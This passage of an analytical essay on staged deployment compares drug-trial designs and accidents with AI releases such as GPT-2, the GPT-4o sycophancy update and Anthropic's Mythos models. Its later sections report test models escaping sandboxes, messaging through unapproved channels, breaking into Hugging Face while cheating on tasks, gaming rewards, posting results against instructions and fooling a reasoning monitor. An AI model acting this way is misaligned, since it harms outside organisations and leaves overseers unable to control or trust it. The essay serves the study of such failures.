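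Smaller steps help only if people also climb more slowly, because the distance they cover during the delay has to be less than the width of the warning zone. Ten steps have to be more than eighteen months apart, so the climb takes about fifteen years instead of five. Twenty steps of half the size can be a little over nine months apart, but the climb still takes about fifteen years. At a state hazard of 0.01 a year, the ten extra years add 0.10 of cumulative hazard. That is a large increase, but worth accepting for a fall in risk from 92 to 20 percent.

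A regulator using the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend could account for the delay when setting the cap, if anyone knew how long the delay was.

Delays may also favor moving in bursts. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models researchers trying to make a discovery when each attempt takes a fixed time to produce a result. If results came immediately, a funder should invest fully until success looked too unlikely, then stop for good. With a delay, it is best to invest in waves, because an earlier attempt whose result is still pending may already have succeeded, which would make new attempts redundant. The funder is waiting for a success, while a staged transition waits for signs of harm, but in both cases an attempt made before the last result arrives is worth less. This works against the steady pace that a convex step hazard favors.

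### When the delay is decades

Evidence of harm from asbestos had one of the longest delays on record. Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that usually appears 30 years or more after exposure. Doctors in South Africa reported the link in 1960, after studying people who had lived or worked near asbestos mines, in many cases decades earlier. But British imports of asbestos stayed high until the mid-1970s. Britain banned the blue and brown kinds in 1985 and the white kind in 1999, but annual deaths from mesothelioma there rose from about 150 in 1968 to about 2,500 in the 2010s.

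An earlier warning came in 1930, when British inspectors reported that asbestos dust scarred the lungs of factory workers. In 1931 the government made rules to control the dust. The rules covered factories that processed asbestos, where the harm had been seen, but many of the people who later died had handled it elsewhere, as builders or shipyard workers.

No society could wait 30 years after every step, and a plan that allowed for the slowest conceivable harm would never reach its second step. The rule matters most for steps that can't be reversed. If the company in the example could withdraw all four systems as soon as the first results came in, it would limit the damage to what had already happened, and a shorter interval might be worth the risk.

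The delay before evidence arrives also differs from one use to another. A developer may discover within weeks that criminals are misusing a system, whereas the effects of AI on children's education take years to show. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once language models are part of secondary schooling, removing them may be impossible even if they clearly harm learning. No single interval between steps would suit both uses. Developers and regulators could instead advance quickly in uses they can withdraw and wait longer between steps in the others.

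Researchers can also try to shorten the delay by gathering evidence without putting a technology on the market, which Gans calls "lab learning." This works well when laboratory conditions resemble real use, as they often do for medicines and building materials, though even drug trials can miss toxicity that appears late. It works less well when the harm depends on how people change their behavior. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test and still alter how millions of people behave after years of use.

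## What dose escalation and phased trials show about learning by steps

Medicine has a longer record of formal staging than any other field. Before selling a drug, a company must test it on a few people and then on more, and a regulator can stop the testing at any stage. Companies have taken thousands of drugs through this process, and official inquiries have examined in detail two trials that went badly wrong.

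### The four phases

A company first tests a drug in cells and animals, then runs three phases of trials in people. A fourth phase begins once the drug is on sale. The pass rates in the table come from Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), which covers 10,954 development programs from 2014 to 2023.

| Stage | Main question | Usual number of people | Share that pass |
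|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | What dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | 47.3% |
| Phase II | Does the drug seem to work in patients, and at what dose? | Up to several hundred | 28.0% |
| Phase III | Does it work better than a placebo or existing treatment, and what are its common side effects? | Several hundred to several thousand | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | None | 91.8% |
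| Phase IV | What rare or slow harms appear in ordinary use? | Everyone who takes it | No pass mark |

Of 1,000 programs that enter Phase I, about 473 reach Phase II, 132 reach Phase III, 73 reach a regulator and 67 end in approval. The overall rate of 6.7 percent is down from 10.4 percent in a 2014 study that used the same database. The decline seems to have paused more recently. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found that industry-wide success rates were the same in 2025 as in 2024.

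A program here is one drug for one disease, so a drug that fails against four diseases and works against a fifth counts as four failures and one success. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, instead compared the number of drugs entering Phase I with the number that won a first approval. The average success rate at leading companies was about 14 percent.

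Companies often drop a drug because it doesn't work or wouldn't sell, and most of these failures have little to do with danger. The Phase I pass rate fell from over 75 percent in 2006–08 to below 40 percent in 2021–23. Citeline attributes this largely to companies looking for signs of benefit earlier, so that they can abandon weak drugs before the expensive trials. A drug company therefore usually has its own reasons to stop when a stage goes badly, but an AI developer may not, because a dangerous system can also be very useful.

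Phase IV exists because even large trials miss some harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the harm could still affect one user in 1,000. Trials can also be too short. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a long trial showed about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it as among those on a placebo. The difference appeared only after about 18 months of use.

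### The 3+3 rule

Phase I trials of cancer drugs try to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate, because a stronger dose usually attacks the tumor better. For decades, most have used the 3+3 rule. Doctors give a low dose to three patients and watch for serious side effects, usually for about a month. If no one has any, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one patient does, three more get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of those three has serious side effects. If two or more patients have serious side effects at any dose, escalation stops and doctors recommend a lower dose.

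Suppose each patient has a chance *p* of a serious side effect at a given dose. The trial moves past that dose if none of the first three has one, or if exactly one does and none of the next three does. The probability is

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³.

| True rate of serious side effects | None in the first three | One in the first three, none in the next three | Chance of moving up |
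|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 17.7% | 91% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 15.1% | 49% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 4.7% | 17% |

One trial in six would move past a dose that seriously harms half of the people who take it. Three patients are such a small sample that even if none is seriously harmed, the result rules out only rates of serious harm above 63 percent. A short run of safe AI releases is weak evidence for the same reason.

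The 3+3 rule works fairly well because toxicity usually rises gradually, which gives doctors several chances to notice it. If three successive doses have toxicity rates of 10, 30 and 50 percent, the chance that a trial escalates past all three is only 8 percent. If a drug instead harmed nobody up to some dose and everybody above it, the trial would get no warning before reaching a toxic dose, though the rule would limit the harm to three patients.

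The 3+3 design's mistakes are usually on the side of caution. If the first four doses cause dose-limiting side effects in 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent of patients, and doctors are looking for a fifth dose that causes them in 30 percent, only about half of trials would reach the fifth dose.

### Designs that use more of the evidence

The 3+3 rule ignores most of a trial's data, since each decision depends only on the patients at the current dose. In 1990 John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method (CRM), which uses every result so far. Researchers choose a target rate of serious side effects, such as 25 percent, and a set of possible curves relating dose to that rate. After each result they use Bayes' rule to update the weight they give each curve. The next patient gets the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target.

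This invented example has three curves, which researchers consider equally likely at first.

| Toxicity if the drug is | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 22% | 35% | 50% | 63% | 74% |
| Moderate | 5% | 12% | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| Mild | 0% | 1% | 6% | 16% | 30% |

The average for dose 3 is 27 percent, the closest to the target, so the original method would start there. If three patients take dose 3 without serious side effects, the mild curve becomes the most likely, the estimate for dose 4 falls from 40 to 28 percent, and the next patient gets dose 4. If one of the three has a serious side effect, the estimates are 32 percent for dose 3 and 19 percent for dose 2, so the next patient gets dose 2. Because many doctors disliked starting at a middle dose, later versions begin at the lowest dose and never skip one.

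The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), which Suyu Liu and Ying Yuan published in 2015, does not require a dose-toxicity curve. Researchers compare the share of patients harmed at the current dose with two limits calculated in advance. For a target of 30 percent, they raise the dose if the share is below about 24 percent, lower it if the share is above about 36 percent, and otherwise keep it the same. If one patient in six is harmed, they raise the dose, and if three are, they lower it. If two are, they treat more patients at the same dose, whereas the 3+3 rule would reject that dose.

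Statisticians compare designs by assuming a true toxicity rate for each dose and simulating thousands of trials. In a 2008 comparison, Alexia Iasonos and colleagues found that CRM identified the right dose more often than the 3+3 rule and gave fewer patients doses too low to help them. Heng Zhou, Ying Yuan and Lei Nie found in 2018 that BOIN was about as accurate as CRM and simpler to run. These studies test the designs only on the kinds of drug that statisticians choose to simulate, almost always ones whose toxicity rises steadily with dose.

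Better rules than 3+3 were slow to catch on. André Rogatko and colleagues examined 1,235 Phase I cancer trials published between 1991 and 2006 and found that only 1.6 percent used a model-based design such as CRM. Doctors could apply the 3+3 rule without a statistician, and its record seemed acceptable.

With all of these designs, researchers still have to wait for side effects to appear. Ying Kuen Cheung and Rick Chappell adapted CRM for slow side effects in 2000. Their version gives a patient halfway through the observation period half the weight of one who has finished it, so a trial can continue while some results are pending. The trial still won't detect harms that appear after the observation period.

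### London, 2006

Phase I trials have a good safety record overall. Jacobson-Kram, of the US Food and Drug Administration, called the trial of the drug TGN1412 the "one glaring failure" in a long history of safe trials.

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, which direct the immune response. The German company TeGenero hoped it would mainly multiply the T cells that calm the immune system. In animals it did so without apparent harm. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the human trial was to start at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of that dose. TeGenero planned to test four groups of eight volunteers, giving six in each group the drug and two a placebo.

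The contractor Parexel began dosing the first group at 8 a.m. on March 13, 2006, infusing the men 10 minutes apart. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the men, described what followed in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial*. Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, followed by fever and falling blood pressure. The drug had set off a cytokine storm, a flood of the chemical signals that cause inflammation. Within 16 hours, all six men who had received it were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. All of them survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

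The first headache could not have started before about 8:50, and by then the researchers had already treated almost everyone. If they had left a day between volunteers, they would have harmed one man instead of six. Blood tests could not have warned them in time either, because under the protocol the samples taken after 8 hours went to an outside laboratory.

TeGenero had foreseen a possible cytokine storm. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes an expert's letter on the company's notepaper that rated the risk as low but did not exclude it. Neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the plan to treat eight people within about two hours. The working party recommended that researchers justify, in every first-in-man protocol, the interval between volunteers, the size of each dose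 increase and the time that laboratory results take to arrive.

According to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*, a British government inquiry under Gordon Duff provisionally concluded that the animal studies had not predicted a safe human dose, although the company had met the formal requirements. Scientists at NIBSC, the British laboratory that tests biological medicines, later found a subtle difference between human and monkey white blood cells that meant no monkey study could have predicted the reaction.

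The trial's later stages could not protect the participants because the first dose was already past the threshold for harm. Researchers had chosen that dose by analogy with another species, and the analogy failed. Advancing in steps protects people only if someone can choose a safe first step, and in London all the evidence for that choice came from outside the staged process.

### Rennes, 2016

Dozens of people had taken the drug safely before the second accident. The Portuguese company Bial was developing BIA 10-2474 for pain, among other possible uses, and hired the French firm Biotrial to test it. The drug blocks the enzyme FAAH, which breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), which independent experts wrote for the French medicines agency, reconstructs the trial.

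Biotrial began with a single dose of 0.25 milligrams, about 1/400 of the dose that animal results suggested was safe for people, and worked up to a single dose of 100 milligrams. Other groups took a daily dose for 10 days.

| Dose | Number of doses | Total taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mg once | 1 | 100 mg | No serious harm |
| 10 mg a day | 10 | 100 mg | No serious harm |
| 20 mg a day | 10 | 200 mg | No serious harm |
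| 50 mg a day | 5 or 6 | 250–300 mg | One death, four others with neurological symptoms |

One volunteer entered hospital in a serious condition on the evening of January 10, 2016, after five daily doses of 50 milligrams, and later died. Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose at 8 the next morning. Four of them developed neurological symptoms, and two of those four still had problems with coordination or memory when they left hospital.

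The committee found no clear warning at lower doses. Two people taking 10 milligrams a day had brief episodes of blurred vision, but the monitors discounted them, partly because nobody on higher doses reported the same thing. Tests on four animal species had not pointed to this kind of brain damage. The committee wrote that the damage occurred "as if something gave way or swung suddenly" at a particular dose or concentration. It thought the drug had probably built up in the brain over several days, so single doses, however large, could not have revealed the danger.

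Earlier stages had nevertheless produced two useful results. Bial had predicted from animals that people would need 10 to 40 milligrams to block the enzyme completely, but about 5 was enough. A dose ten times higher offered little further benefit and could only make the drug attach to other targets, which the committee thought probably caused the harm. Measurements also showed that at high doses the amount of drug in the blood rose faster than the dose. But when the 50-milligram group started, the latest complete blood data came from the 10-milligram group, two steps back. The step to 50 milligrams was also a 2.5-fold increase, after the dose had doubled at each earlier step. ANSM's experts wanted smaller increases at higher doses, and data from the previous group before each increase.

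The government inspectors D'Autume and Duhamel (2016) examined how Biotrial ran the trial and concluded, in *Enquête sur des incidents graves*, that the protocol broke no rule but protected the volunteers poorly. The protocol called for a halt to the escalation if at least half of a group had severe side effects, but set no limit for life-threatening ones. It also had no rule for when to stop dosing within a group.

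The inspectors identified three major failings after the first volunteer fell ill. Biotrial had acknowledged that the drug might be linked to his illness, but it gave the others another dose without asking the hospital how he was. It also did not tell them what had happened or ask whether they still consented. Dosing stopped on January 11, but Biotrial and Bial did not inform the regulator until January 14. The health minister adopted all 19 of the inspectors' recommendations and threatened to suspend Biotrial's authorization unless it produced a plan within a month, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Biotrial doit fournir un plan d'action*.

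### What the European guidelines changed

After the London trial, Duff's group recommended that researchers give the first dose of a new, riskier drug to one person and then wait long enough for any reaction to develop, as CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* describes. The European Medicines Agency included this in a 2007 guideline. It also told companies to consider starting higher-risk drugs at the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people, instead of working down from the highest dose that animals tolerate. By later estimates, the first dose of TGN1412 had occupied about 90 percent of the drug's targets on T cells.

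The guideline applied mainly to drugs that looked risky beforehand, and BIA 10-2474 had not looked risky. The agency revised it in 2017 to cover first trials more broadly, including those with repeated doses. Researchers now have to review the data from earlier groups before each increase and set a maximum exposure in advance. For healthy volunteers, that maximum should generally stay within the range expected to have the desired effect. Researchers should normally treat one person in each group before the others. They should stop dosing after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after two severe but less dangerous ones in the same group. The rule on serious reactions would have prevented the volunteers in Rennes from receiving their sixth dose.

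Each revision followed an accident. The regulators were able to improve the staging by trial and error because each error had harmed six people or fewer.

### Four assumptions, applied to AI

Trial designers assume that a higher dose of the same drug is at least as toxic as a lower one, so if one dose proves too harmful, they rule out every dose above it. Training a stronger AI model is closer to testing a new drug, because the developer gets a different system and finds out what it can do afterward. Accidents may even become rarer as models improve, which is why Bostrom's treacherous turn is hard to spot. The assumption works much better when a developer gives the same model more users, more tools or more time to work unsupervised, because the model doesn't change and more use brings more opportunities for harm.

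The 3+3 calculation also assumes that patients' reactions are independent. If a dose has a 30 percent chance of harming everyone who takes it and otherwise harms nobody, the rule lets it through 70 percent of the time instead of 49 percent, and testing 300 people instead of three would not help. An AI model's users share a risk in the same way if the model has a hidden flaw, but not if the danger is misuse by a few of them. A shared flaw can show up in a very small test. The drug tested in London harmed all six treated volunteers and the one tested in Rennes harmed five of six, so treating one person first would probably have revealed the danger in each trial. Developers can apply this by giving one small group access to a new model and waiting before they add anyone else, though this won't reveal a flaw that stays hidden during the wait.

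A trial can accept a one-in-six chance of escalating past a very toxic dose only because the harm stops with a few people who agreed to the risk. This is the assumption that AI most clearly breaks, since a misused or escaped system can harm people who don't use it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The oral polio vaccine poses a similar problem because it contains a live, weakened virus that can spread from vaccinated children and occasionally regain its strength. In 2016 countries jointly withdrew one of the vaccine's three strains, but outbreaks descended from that strain continued for years. Once harm can spread on its own, stopping a trial no longer stops the harm, which can reach people who never agreed to the risk.

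Finally, someone outside the company can end a drug trial or refuse to approve the drug. Britain's regulator suspended the TGN1412 trial the day after the infusions. In Rennes the companies were slow to report, which delayed the regulator's response, so even a regulator with full powers depends on prompt information. AI developers mostly decide for themselves when a test result should stop them, and they have less freedom to wait. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, so a drug company can spend a decade on trials and still sell without competition, whereas a leading AI developer may be only months ahead of its rivals.

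The comparison is therefore strongest for widening access to a finished model that stays under its developer's control, and weak for increasing capability or for models that anyone can download. But several of medicine's working rules don't depend on the four assumptions. Writing stopping rules in advance and waiting for the previous group's results would help with AI too. Developers could also follow ANSM's advice to take smaller steps toward the top. AI companies tend to do the reverse, multiplying the computing power for each new generation by a large factor.

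### Drug-style approval for AI

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a regulator modeled on the FDA that could require companies to get approval before selling the most dangerous algorithms. *Safe before sale* (2023), written by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop and published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, proposes a version for large AI models. Developers would have to prove that their systems were safe enough at several approval gates during development and release. Regulators and outside evaluators would get direct access to the evidence, and monitoring would continue after release, as in Phase IV.

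The best argument for such a system is that it gets companies to produce knowledge they otherwise wouldn't. Drug companies run large controlled trials because they can't sell without them. A rule that only punished harm afterward would give them less reason to look for it.

Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined how well this would transfer in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They identify several places where the fit is poor:

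- A drug is a fixed molecule, but developers keep updating AI models, and other companies build products on them, so it's hard to say what exactly the regulator has approved.
- Drug regulators know broadly what kinds of harm to look for, whereas people can't yet list or put probabilities on the harms of advanced AI.
- Harm from AI can spread to people who never used the product.
- Many parties share responsibility for an AI system, including its developer, the companies that adapt it and those that deploy it.

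Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether, but suggest that governments could first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods. The second problem is probably the most serious, because a Phase III trial measures an outcome that its designers chose in advance. An AI regulator could measure whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology, but it has no accepted test for whether a model would seize power if it could.

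Other critics object to the harm done by delay. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans had fallen by more than half after a 1962 law required proof that drugs worked, with little gain in quality. People who die waiting for a good drug are harder to notice than people killed by a bad one, so regulators tend to be too cautious. Wildavsky objected to trial without error on similar grounds. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2023 essay that licensing AI models would be unenforceable, because the knowledge and hardware are widely available, and would concentrate power in the few companies able to comply.

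These criticisms are strongest for products whose worst failures are limited. If a drug may kill some of its users, the lives lost to delay can be weighed against the lives saved by caution, and a regulator can be too strict or too lenient. The case for strict approval is much stronger if a product could kill everyone. But the regulator then also needs a test that detects the danger, and without one, the approval process would mostly add delay.

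### Approval, withdrawal and liability

In *Regulation with Experimentation* (2022), Emeric Henry, Marco Loseto and Marco Ottaviani compare three ways to control a risky product: requiring approval, ordering its withdrawal, and making its maker pay for harm. In their model, a company first pays for experiments and decides whether to launch. Learning continues after the launch, perhaps at a different speed, and the product can be withdrawn if enough bad news arrives.

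Approval and withdrawal depend on each other. Suppose a good product benefits society by 1 unit a year for 10 years and a bad one harms it by 4 units a year.

| What happens if the product is bad | Highest chance of a bad product worth approving |
|---|---|
| Nobody can withdraw it | 20% |
| People discover the harm and withdraw it after five years | 33% |
| People discover the harm and withdraw it after one year | 71% |
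| It does damage of 1,000 at once | 1% |

A regulator can be lenient at the start if people will discover harm quickly and can act on it. In the last row, withdrawing the product doesn't help because the damage is already done, so all the protection has to come before launch. A chatbot that gives poor medical advice belongs near the third row. Published model weights are closer to the first, and a system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe belongs in the last.

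Liability, by contrast, may lead a company to abandon a product that would have been good for society, because the company pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit. Henry and colleagues therefore recommend shielding companies from liability when much of the benefit goes to other people. When little of it does, they favor liability because it discourages companies from experimenting too much.

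Liability also cannot make a company pay more than it owns. If a developer with assets of 100 faces a 1 percent chance of causing damage of 10,000, the expected damage is 100, but its own expected loss is at most 1. It would launch for any profit above that. Insurance wouldn't fully solve this, because no insurer could pay for a large enough catastrophe either.

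## What staged releases of AI systems have revealed

Since 2019, several AI developers have voluntarily released models in stages and published accounts of what happened. Those accounts help test the premises of iterative deployment, especially that developers will notice harms, have time to fix them, and stop the release when they can't.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs of text, in February 2019. The company had trained four versions and worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. It first published only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It then released the versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

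*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did in those nine months. Four outside research groups studied the models, and the company watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found some talk of misuse, which had declined by May, and almost nobody with the skill to carry it out. The company admitted that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

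OpenAI saw no harm serious enough to make it hold back the largest GPT-2 model. The release was a weak test of iterative deployment because there was nothing to repair. It did show that a developer can't hold back a model for long if others can build one like it. Students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI released its largest, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a workable strategy.

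OpenAI's 2025 post cites the withholding of GPT-2 as an example of a view the company has since given up. Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI's 2019 paper supports him, because it describes using findings from smaller models to make decisions about larger ones, which OpenAI now calls iterative deployment.

### The update that users liked

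On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through three earlier stages.

The update did well in automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, who liked it, and launched it based on their response. User approval is a poor test for sycophancy because sycophantic answers tend to please users.

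The fault also seems to have come from a combination of changes. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but together they weakened the part of training that had kept flattery in check. Developers who approve small changes one at a time can miss such a problem.

The fault became clear within days of the full release. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had seen it and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode did not threaten society as a whole, but OpenAI acknowledged risks to users' mental health and gave no estimate of how many people the update had harmed. Seven weeks before the launch, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from AI, had told Fortune that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behavior before developers have fully dealt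 with it.

OpenAI changed its process as well as the model. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to block launches over bad behavior even when the measurements looked good. It had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it, but it concluded that no launch is small. The case supports the premises that people notice harms and can undo a step when the harm appears within days and the developer runs the system. It also shows that a small trial can give false reassurance.

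### Defenders first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before other companies built similar models.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, and had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers. The maintainers had patched only 75, partly because many of the reports were recent. Repairs took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic also concluded that people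 could no longer repair flaws as fast as AI could find them.

This was useful evidence on whether people have time to fix problems. But Anthropic had made wider access depend instead on whether it could build strong enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On May 22 it wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted defenders. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had additional safeguards that blocked dangerous requests. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch. If the safeguards hold, slow patching matters less, but the public is relying on them while many flaws remain.

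Researchers at Amazon got around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and on June 12 the US government restricted foreigners' access to both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small, because weaker public models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

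Access restrictions also failed in some cases. A small group of unauthorized users reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Next Web. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that two weeks later the group still had access but had not used the model for attacks. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes an earlier leak in 2022. Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Anthropic could still shut off its unauthorized users, which was not possible once Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked.

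Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that by June Anthropic had expanded Project Glasswing to roughly 200 organizations in more than 15 countries. OpenAI also gives vetted users fuller access to its models' hacking abilities. Both companies are staging access to a finished model, whose capability arrived all at once when the company trained it. This kind of staging most resembles a drug trial.

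### Tests that reached real systems

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack by giving it practice targets in an isolated computing environment. Anthropic and OpenAI intended their tests to be a safe stage before any outsider used the models. In 2026 several companies found that their models had entered real organizations' systems during such tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account. In July, models that were supposed to work alone and offline reached the internet, exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and entered the systems of Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible, and it was mostly trying to cheat on its tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the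 models discussed with one another were among those 198.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. One of its teams saw unapproved messages and internet access in late May. When the models' activity caused an outage in early July, the security staff who responded didn't know what that team had seen. They repaired the affected service, and OpenAI restarted the tests. The models found another way out within days. Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI's alarm did not go off until July 19, and the company connected the two events on July 20.

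On the same day, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model that it had earlier withdrawn from staff use and then restored. OpenAI wrote that the experience had reinforced the value of iterative deployment. It also described a small failure in which the model posted a research result on a public website after being told to report only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but the failure could not be fully undone because outside researchers had already seen the method and used it to set new records.

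OpenAI had learned from the long-running model to monitor whole sequences of actions, but it had not applied that lesson everywhere. It checked the models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct in many of its large training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the hacking tests. When the company later ran its improved monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face.

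OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's setup had left them connected. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

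Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If such runs occurred at random, a trial of 300 runs would have about a 1 percent chance of including one. Four of the six came from repeated runs of a single test, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows why developers may need to search a very large record to find a rare failure.

Anthropic at first thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims. By September it had found a fourth incident, from January, and changed its mind about the first three. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Its audits before release had not warned of misbehavior this serious. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the worst case, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor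 that nothing was real.

Other developers had similar problems. Meta disclosed that a model in development had entered a third party's system after an independent testing company made a configuration error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 cases in which major developers' AI agents defied users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results.

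No one died in these failures, but the people whose systems the models entered had never agreed to take part in a test. The third premise is that people notice harms, and the companies were slow to do so even where their own records contained the evidence.

### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to deploy. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28. It now monitors every tool-using training run and test of its stronger models, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work. Staff are supposed to stop a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

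*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. Sam Altman said the break-in had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident alone. It had also discovered that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules, which required it to pause development at that level. That earlier commitment may have contributed as much to the pause as the break-in did.

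Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on July 23, the day it began its review, and then paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had already acted on smaller warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in February the company threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them.

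Anthropic also admits that it had been producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and that reviewers had sometimes dismissed real warnings as false alarms. Flawed tasks therefore stayed in training too long, and the company suspects they contributed to the July incidents. Its record supports the premise that a developer will stop, at least for weeks and at its own expense, but it also shows that a developer can run short of time for repairs well before anyone decides to pause.

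### Internal use comes first

By the time developers release a model to the public, they have already trained and tested it, and their own staff have often used it for months. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing the model and 15 weeks before Fable 5 reached the public. In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model, which the public could not use, had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

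State risk starts building up during this earlier period. The research model that led the Hugging Face break-in would not have appeared in a record of public releases. OpenAI also ran the model without its product safeguards to measure its full abilities. In later tests, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and controls could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding computer systems. A company can therefore stage its public releases carefully while its own staff work with stronger models under weaker protection.

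Developers have begun to stage internal use too. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic added a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behavior before letting staff use it widely as an autonomous agent. Nearly all of that model's severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. A day is long enough to catch a model that misbehaves often, but the failures in the hacking tests took weeks or months to discover.

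Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag, a model would be released to the public before it was used in AI research. Society would get more warning, but people would also have less time to prepare before criminals got strong models. For a model like Mythos, it is probably better to begin with a short period of closely monitored internal use, then give vetted defenders access, and then release it to the public.

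### When a model takes the situation for a test

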